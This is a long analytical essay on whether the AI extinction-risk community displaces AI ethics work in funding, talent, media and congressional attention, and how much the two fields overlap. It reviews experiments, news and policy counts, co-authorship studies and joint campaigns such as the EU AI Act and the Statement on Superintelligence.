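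AI ethics researchers fared much worse in 2025, when the NSF under the Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand grants and singled out research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. These subjects are much closer to AI ethics than to alignment. But officials said they objected to the subjects themselves, and they would have objected even if nobody had ever worried about a rogue AI.

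At companies, too, one manager may have to choose between funding ethics and funding alignment. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team that November. Between those two cuts, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI dissolved that team too, in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Teams of both kinds evidently lost out to product development, although in 2023 money had seemed to be moving from ethics to alignment.

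None of the grants and closures described here is a clear case of money being diverted from one community to the other. A clear case would be a company that sacked its fairness researchers and used their salaries to hire alignment researchers, or a foundation that closed a programme on discrimination to open one on extinction. Such a case would be especially hard to find at companies because, as bradleclerc notes, their research budgets aren't public.

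The competition may be most direct in universities. A department with one vacant post in computer science can hire someone who studies bias in lending or someone who studies deceptive models, but usually not both. Outside money can also change what existing staff work on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a fund for safety research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists winners chosen from over 100 proposals, including researchers at Morgan State University, the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto. Some of the applicants could presumably have worked on present harms instead, and students tend to work on whatever their professor has a grant for.

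People may therefore be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Ethics institutes have to compete with those salaries. If an engineer costs $130,000 a year, a Humanity AI grant of $500,000 pays for fewer than four engineers for a year, while Redwood will have more than $35 million a year. An ethics institute might lose the only employee who knows how to test a large model even if it keeps all its grants.

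The two communities mostly compete for a small group of people who understand machine learning and are willing to earn less than a company would pay them. Many ethicists are lawyers, sociologists or campaigners, whom no alignment laboratory is trying to hire as engineers. Coefficient Giving is also recruiting pure mathematicians and staff from AI companies, few of whom would otherwise have joined DAIR. Both communities need more people with machine learning skills, and training them would help ethicists more than campaigning against alignment grants.

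### What the larger side can buy

Ethicists have a stronger complaint, which holds even if extinction-risk donors would never have given them money. Those donors pay for researchers, reports, conferences and offices in Washington. A congressional aide who needs a witness at short notice will call an organisation that has a recent report and somebody available to testify. If one community has ten times as many such people, it will probably get more of the calls.

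On this view, each side's share of the money matters most. If Humanity AI's $100 million a year is a crude stand-in for all ethics funding, and Coefficient Giving's total for all extinction-risk funding, the ethics side would have about 22% of the combined money at 2025 levels. If interest in extinction risk then raised ethics funding by 10%, to $110 million, while extinction-risk funding rose to $1 billion, the ethicists' share would fall to about 10%. They might well lose influence even though their funding had grown.

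Alexander's argument doesn't cover competition for attention. If extinction-risk donors switched to pandemics, ethicists would get none of their money, but they would have fewer rivals for the attention of people who write AI laws. An ethicist can therefore accept everything Alexander says about earmarking and still wish the donors would fund something else.

How much a smaller share of the money matters to one community depends on how the other spends its share. Extinction-risk groups were helping to protect Colorado's law on discrimination when they lobbied against the federal moratorium on state AI laws, so ethicists had no reason to want them to have less money. But when those groups lobby for limits on open-weight models, more funding for them works against people who depend on such models for independent research.

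Both communities also contend with political spending by companies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that in 2022 Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying. More recently, bradleclerc reports, Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation, set out to raise $125 million. That is more than Humanity AI plans to spend in a year on all five of its subjects. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. None of this money is meant for people who work on biased benefits software.

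### Fellows in Congress

The best-known example of money buying access is Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows. Politico reported in October 2023 that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

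The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay for staff in Congress and the federal government. Many offices have no other way to get someone who understands the technology.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trained and placed the fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, and that Horizon took no positions on policy. Fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Some fellows' work had nothing to do with extinction. One helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others had worked on auditing AI tools for equity. Horizon also refused money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to obtain a particular policy.

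The dispute continued in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, in addition to the $2.9 million Open Philanthropy had given to start it. Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws in which their funder had a stake. Horizon repeated that it did not screen applicants by opinion. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

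The newspaper's most suggestive example is Senator Jim Banks, who had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Many people who fear extinction want to keep such chips from China, but so do many national security hawks. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so it is hard to know whether Banks would have acted differently without the fellow.

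Zwetsloot's answer deals well with the suspicion that a donor was instructing fellows, but less well with the complaint about unequal influence. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and an adviser who knows a lot about engineered viruses will naturally notice a bill's effect on them. This can affect what her senator hears about even without orders from Moskovitz. The effect also lasts, since Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the organisation to donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

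Ethics funders could also pay for fellows at fairly low cost. Most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000, so even with training and health insurance, $2 million a year might pay for a dozen people who know about discrimination in housing or surveillance at work. That would correct some of the imbalance, though two sets of donors instead of one would then be paying for senators' advisers. Zwetsloot himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were not a long-term solution, because the government needs permanent experts.

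## Whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms

Attention is harder to trace than grants. When ethicists say that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, they may mean that people worry less about discrimination or fraud, that newspapers print less about them, or that legislators spend less time on them. Researchers have tested the claim about worry fairly well, and the results count against it. The claims about newspapers and legislators are more plausible because front-page space and hearing time are limited, but nobody seems to have run a test that could confirm them.

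### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, used 4,800 Americans.

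Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that any difference in answers would come from the subject, not the writing.

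Participants then rated whether AI could cause each existential risk, immediate risk and benefit, how likely each was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. P is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the table gives the P values they corrected for this.

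| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
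| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the changes for those risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. Participants, even those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

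The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This was the largest change in the table, though it missed the usual 0.05 threshold by 0.001. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, where the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The earlier fall may have been a fluke, or something about the second experiment may have produced it. Half of that experiment's participants were British, and each rated a single statement about immediate harms, while participants in the third experiment rated several.

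Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. This is weaker than their paper's title, but it is what their results support. A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

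The main weakness of the experiments is that participants can rate one risk highly without rating another lower. A participant can give both bias and extinction an eight, whereas a senator with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and offered some a petition to sign, which are closer to real choices, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than months of news. When the experiments ran in early 2024, no swarm of AI agents had broken into a company, so the same headlines might affect people differently now.

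In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the scenario. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, a claim they tested on 1,063 respondents. If extinction holds so little public attention, it is unlikely to be displacing much else. Their argument also gives extinction-risk campaigners a self-interested reason to talk about present harms.

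Ordinary polls are less useful here, even when they cover both kinds of risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 experts and 400 registered American voters on the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, ranging from discrimination to existential catastrophe. A poll like this can show which risks people consider worse, but not whether one worry has replaced another. To learn that, pollsters would have to survey the same people again after a wave of news about extinction risk.

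### Earlier evidence from 2023

Before these experiments, there was very little evidence on whether attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms, though many people had confident opinions. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the extinction-risk side complained about this and collected what data he could find.

The most ambitious part of his analysis used Google searches since January 2022. He assumed that searches for a subject such as algorithmic bias depend on interest in extinction risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes unrelated to either. Extinction and algorithmic bias might both attract searches just because AI is in the news, so his model estimates what happens to searches about bias when interest in extinction rises but general interest in AI stays the same.

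He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit for how much something normally varies. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59) and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49), while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (0.10 to 0.44). Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

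Among the harms he looked at, he treated only copyright as a possible case of displacement. But his results include a second possible case, because searches for "AI ethics" changed by −0.1, with an interval of −0.24 to −0.02, which also excludes zero. Total searches for each topic still rose after the alarm of spring 2023, so at worst they rose less than they otherwise would have.

These estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. The pause letter, for example, frightened people about extinction but also cited Bender, who then helped write the best-known reply, so it prompted searches for both. Copyright is a poor test because people also search for it when they have no interest in AI. As a check, he confirmed that interest in extinction raised searches for Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others on that side, but in his model it also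 slightly lowered searches for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He rightly called the exercise weak evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues raise the same problem about the claim that extinction talk distracts people by feeding hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in some of the money, proponents of the claim would still have to explain how making AI companies richer reduces attention to biased software. More investment could just as easily lead to more products, more failures and more complaints.

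The researcher also found that prominent ethicists gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. But many of the new followers may have come for the fight over extinction. An ethicist who spends the year explaining on television why extinction is a fantasy can get a lot of attention without drawing any to people harmed by present systems, such as a man who lost his benefits because of a faulty program.

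His policy evidence looked good at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump has since revoked, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who complained that same month that hypothetical harms were diverting resources, called the order "quite comprehensive".

The other early study was a project for a course on AI safety. Its author surveyed 82 people and varied whether they answered questions about AI safety or AI bias first. If thinking about one danger distracts people from the other, they should have rated whichever subject came second as less important. They didn't, whether he asked how serious the problem was, whether there should be policy on it, or whether research on it deserved money. The only significant effect was in the opposite direction, with people who answered the safety questions first giving more support to policy on bias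 (a standardised effect of 0.23).

People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, though in a sample of 82 the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. The significant effect is even less certain, because three measures in two directions make six comparisons. If order never mattered, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one result that reached the 5% threshold. The survey is little more than a nice, small early version of what Hoes and Gilardi did with 130 times as many people.

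### Limited worry and limited space

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people have a limited capacity for worrying, so becoming more afraid of one threat makes them less afraid of others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good opportunity to test this, because people developed a major new fear within weeks and researchers already had surveys about climate change.

Studies during the COVID pandemic gave little support to the hypothesis that worry about one threat reduces worry about another. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished. Sisco and colleagues later compared worry with attention. Greater worry about COVID did not go with less worry about climate change, but people posted less about climate on Twitter as they posted more about the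 virus.

So people can apparently stay worried about something after they stop talking about it. This fits the Zurich experiments, in which people stayed worried about present harms, but it should not reassure ethicists much, because their complaint is largely about what people discuss. COVID and climate change are also less closely related than two dangers from the same technology. Air pollution and climate change would be a closer parallel, since burning fuel causes both, and air pollution contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths. But rich countries mostly controlled their air pollution before they took up climate change, so their history is a poor test of whether worry about climate change would have displaced worry about air pollution.

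Sociologists have separately studied the limits on institutions' attention. Hilgartner and Bosk argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) that problems compete for space in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, such as a newspaper's columns or a committee's days, that doesn't grow with the number of problems. Dramatic and novel problems have an advantage, which ought to favour extinction risk over present harms such as an error in a housing database.

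In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Zhu proposed a stricter version of the claim, that attention is zero-sum and one issue can gain it only if others lose it. He found signs of this in how the Gulf War, the recession and the budget deficit competed for Americans' attention.

Even if a newspaper has room for only a fixed number of stories, coverage of extinction risk doesn't necessarily displace coverage of present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year about the dangers of AI, 90 on present harms and 10 on extinction. The next year it runs 200, with 140 on present harms and 60 on extinction. The additional 100 stories have replaced stories on other topics, perhaps football or cryptocurrency, while present harms have gained 50.

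Hilgartner and Bosk distinguished two kinds of competition: problems compete with each other for space, and rival descriptions of the same problem compete to be the accepted one. Alarm about extinction may help everyone who works on AI in the first competition, by making AI a bigger subject, but hurt ethicists in the second, by leading people to equate "the AI problem" with runaway machines. When an editor runs a weekly AI column, or a committee sets aside one hearing for AI, the space for AI is already set, so the two communities compete for the same slot, as they did at the 2023 summit.

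Institutional attention may also eventually affect what people worry about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Swedish research which found that people came to see an issue as more important over time when traditional news media covered it more. If extinction stories displaced news coverage of discrimination for a year, readers might gradually care less about discrimination, and a ten-minute experiment would not detect this change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction risk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms.

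### What newspapers have printed

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the largest relevant count of news stories. It covers English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and uses GPT-4o to find and classify the harms they mention. At least one harm appeared in 16,312 articles, and many mentioned several.

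About half the articles (50.6%) covered what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic damage and deception. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, much less than one would guess from the complaints of 2023. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, and privacy in 13.6%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

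In this sample, extinction had not taken over the news about AI's dangers, but ethicists could still have lost substantial coverage. About 1,180 of the articles mentioned existential risks and about 2,120 mentioned discrimination. If every article in the first group had replaced one on discrimination, discrimination would have lost over a third of the 3,300 articles it would otherwise have had. That worst case is unlikely, because some articles surely mention both and others would have replaced stories about something else. But even a small share of the news for extinction could be large compared with the coverage of the subject it displaces.

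The classification is also rough. In a sample that two researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with theirs, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. About 15% of its labels in the sample were plainly wrong. Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories where GPT-4o found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably under-represented.

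*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers six countries and uses different categories. In American outlets, 20.2% of the articles covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". These figures can't be used to compare coverage of ethics and extinction, because the second category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as machines that pursue their own goals, and we can't tell how much of it is about extinction.

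"Discrimination" is almost as ambiguous. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained about, for example, chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. AI ethicists have spent years on cases like these last two, and would not feel that articles about Gemini's images had given their concerns a fair share of attention.

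Neither count separates the months before the alarm of 2023 from the months after. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) makes a similar comparison and reports that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT appeared. The share taken up by warnings tripled. But the articles also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones, and such vague warnings may not help either community much.

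Only one count, a small Swedish one, both separates the two kinds of risk and follows them over time. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI from 2000 to October 2023. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT, but short-term ones increased more. Politicians and non-profits wrote nothing about long-term risks. Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11.

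Talk of extinction could bring attention to other problems, as one pair of articles suggests. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose headline translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second piece, also worked on the study and left the classification of her own articles to colleagues. If the second piece was a reply, as the dates suggest, an editor gave space to those "real problems" because someone else had written about doom. This is only one case, but the distraction argument does not account for this kind of spillover.

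### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent count for legislatures. It covers 684 American federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned, and whether the document set out detailed measures against each risk or only covered it in a few sentences.

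| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
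| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention a machine pursuing its own goals, the danger at the centre of Bostrom's argument. Nearly four times as many set out detailed measures against discrimination as against such a machine. Privacy and fraud are covered far more often than either. An ethicist could reply that "dangerous capabilities" is also an extinction concern, and it appears in 123 documents, compared with 87 for discrimination. Inequality, bad jobs and concentrated power are among ethicists' main concerns, but they get as little coverage as machines pursuing their own goals, or less.

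National security is much more likely than extinction risk to be dominating federal attention. It comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, compared with 170 for health care and social assistance. This fits what happened at the British and American safety institutes, which dropped bias from their agendas as they turned towards security. The extinction-risk community hadn't led that turn. If something in Washington is crowding out work on discrimination, fear of China is at least as likely a cause as fear of superintelligence.

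The counts measure how often officials write about a risk, not what they do about it. A bill that died without a hearing counts as much as a law. The collection leaves out most general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against workplace discrimination, and it leaves out state laws, which include most of the important laws on AI. The labels aren't fully reliable either. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same classification project, warns that the language model misapplied the category "governance failure", so the high count for that category is meaningless.

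Above all, a six-year total can't show what would have happened without the extinction-risk community. Publicity about AI since 2023 may have raised the number of documents that mention discrimination to 87, or the number might have reached 120 if congressional offices had spent less time on catastrophic risks.

### A test that could find displacement

Settling whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms within institutions would require changing only how much attention they give to extinction risk. Comparing the months before and after a famous letter doesn't isolate that effect, because such letters appear when AI is already in the news.

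Random assignment would test whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. A research group could offer briefings on extinction risk to legislators in half the states, chosen at random, and offer the others the same briefings two years later. It would then count hearings, bills and votes on AI in both groups, separating those about catastrophe from those about present harms. Assigning whole states is better than assigning individuals, because members of the same legislature talk to each other and share a calendar.

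Suppose the briefings led to 50 extra hearings on catastrophe. If the briefed states also held 20 fewer hearings on present harms than the others, each extra hearing on catastrophe would have displaced 0.4 of a hearing on present harms. If they held 10 more, alarm about extinction would have increased attention to present harms. The group should also count hearings unrelated to AI, because the extra hearings might take time from subjects such as roads and schools. With only 50 states, and a lot of variation between them, the experiment might miss a modest effect, so it would probably need to run for several legislative sessions.

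Researchers could run a similar experiment by offering editors stories about extinction in randomly chosen weeks. This would be cheaper, but newspapers copy one another, so a story placed in one paper could soon affect papers in the comparison group. Both designs would measure the effect of a little more talk about extinction, which may differ from the effect of a national panic.

Until someone does this, it is reasonable to reject the strong versions of the distraction argument. Reading about extinction does not generally make people indifferent to present harms. Extinction did not dominate English-language news about AI's harms up to late 2024, or American federal documents up to January 2026. All the evidence is compatible with either a moderate loss or a moderate gain in coverage of a particular subject, or in time on a particular committee.

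The data also stop too early. The news counts end almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and the count of federal documents ends six months before it. Since then, company leaders have asked to slow down and the president has had to respond. If talk of extinction can displace present harms from front pages and committee hearings, it should have done so in the second half of 2026. Anyone could begin to check this with a newspaper archive and a list of hearings.

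## How far the two communities work together

The two communities seldom write papers together, although the usual figures make them look more separate than they are. Despite competing for grants and headlines, they have both campaigned for the same law several times since 2021, usually against an opponent they disliked more than they disliked each other.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two communities are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 associated with ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that contained the terms but were about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or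 pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. They classed authors the same way, using all of each person's papers.

They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written one together. Their main measure, homophily, is the share of links that join people from the same group, and it was 83.1%. Their figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethicists and 17 join one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 links would have stayed within a group, rather than 83.

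It is unclear how the paper counted the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564, compared with 27% who are pure safety and 22% who are pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety, and 68.2% of ethicists' links within ethics. These figures produce the overall 83.1% only if everyone counted belongs to one side or the other. So the calculation apparently either leaves out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the fields, or assigns each of them to the nearer side.

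A paper counts as mixed if it has even one term from the second list, and the lists contain similar terms, such as "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. Even so, only 9.5% of the papers are mixed. The share of researchers who seriously work on both subjects is probably well below half, but well above what one would guess from the headline figure.

The study uses "safety" loosely too. Only one of its eight groups of safety terms concerns catastrophe, and the others include "out-of-distribution", "explainability" and "validation". An engineer who gets a driverless car to recognise pedestrians in fog could easily count as a safety researcher without having thought about extinction. The study also leaves out preprints and blogs, where the extinction-risk community publishes much of its work.

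Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair of a safety researcher and an ethicist. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections, but their detailed results count authors: the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people, the figure was still 86.4%. The network depends on a few people who publish with many others, as many academic networks do, and the division between the fields adds little to this dependence.

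The two fields are also closer than the word "schism" suggests. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethicists. By this measure, ethicists are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, but if only chains of three links or fewer are counted, they are closer to one another.

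Co-authorship can't measure hostility, because a researcher who has never heard of the other field looks the same in the network as one who despises it. People may also publish separately because they specialize in different things, as cancer surgeons and economists who study cigarette taxes do. Separation can still be wasteful. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors looking for bias could use the tools safety researchers have built for examining the inside of a model. They would also like tests that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly, since improving one may make the other worse.

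### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields by subject rather than by co-authorship. They collected the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field, and listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. If a paper from an ethics conference fits best in a category from the safety list, the fields overlap on that subject.

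Researchers have found seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics study, including models nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse. The two fields often study them for different purposes. For example, both want to know why a model did what it did. If a bank's model turns down a loan, an ethicist wants an explanation that the applicant can use to challenge the decision, while a safety researcher wants to look inside a model to check whether it is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. A diagram of the relevant part of the neural network wouldn't help the applicant.

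Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethicists study software that manages workers, the collection of people's data without consent, and what people can do about an automated decision that goes against them. Safety researchers study AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethicists also often involve the people a system affects in designing or testing it, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

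Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the two fields were in each year. The fields have been getting closer, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. One plausible reason is that safety researchers used to write about hypothetical machines and toy environments, and can now study products with millions of users. Another, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention, is that researchers increasingly write with AI tools that make abstracts sound alike. Similar abstracts also don't imply agreement, since two papers can use the same vocabulary to argue for opposite policies.

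The study also relied on one person's judgement for every category. The laboratories it used as sources of safety papers include Google Research and Meta, so its sample probably contains plenty of ordinary engineering. The two fields probably do overlap, but the measured size of the overlap depends on these choices.

### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the divide:

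- In **radical confrontation**, people try mainly to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often ends in personal attacks that put off newcomers.
- In **disengagement**, people refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by saying they would rather get on with the technical work.
- In **compartmentalized coexistence**, people share conferences and committees but divide up the subjects. One group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other.
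- In **critical bridging**, people set out exactly where they disagree and look for particular problems to work on together.

They recommend the last, and want researchers to start with shared problems instead of trying to reconcile whole worldviews. They admit that this may undervalue confrontation, which can be useful when a compromise would make a bad policy look respectable.

Criticism of coexistence is probably too harsh. A conference with separate rooms for fairness and alignment won't teach either group much, but a political campaign can succeed without its members learning about each other's ideas. The groups that defeated the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 each called their own senators, without first discussing longtermism together.

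### European law and autonomous weapons

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems mainly by how people used them, so it barely covered models that could be used for almost anything. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to bring these general-purpose models under the law. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute and a group of ethicists that included Gebru published a brief with the same demand. The Future of Life Institute worried that the most powerful systems would escape regulation, while the ethicists pointed to harms already built into the models' training data and to developers who used legal disclaimers to pass responsibility on to their customers.

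In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, but negotiators kept the duties in the agreement they reached in December. The two communities seem to have worked in parallel more than together, and their efforts were hardly the only reason the duties survived. Agreeing that the law should cover the models also postponed the question of which harms developers had to look for. That question returned a year later in the fight over the code of practice, which went badly for those who wanted developers to look for discrimination.

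Opposition to weapons that select and attack targets on their own is an older common cause. Human-rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and two years later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. A drone that recognises its targets by their faces might kill the wrong person, and anyone who expects people to lose control of AI has reason to oppose arming it. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

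### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the much more ambitious *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed by the launch on 22 October, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

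Hardin (2026), the institute's press officer, lists the best-known signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They include Bengio and Hinton, but also Steve Bannon (once Trump's chief strategist), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), evangelical leaders, a retired admiral and Prince Harry. Daron Acemoglu may be the most interesting signatory, because in 2021 his defenders wanted people to worry about AI's present effects instead of superintelligence, and he was now asking governments to prohibit superintelligence.

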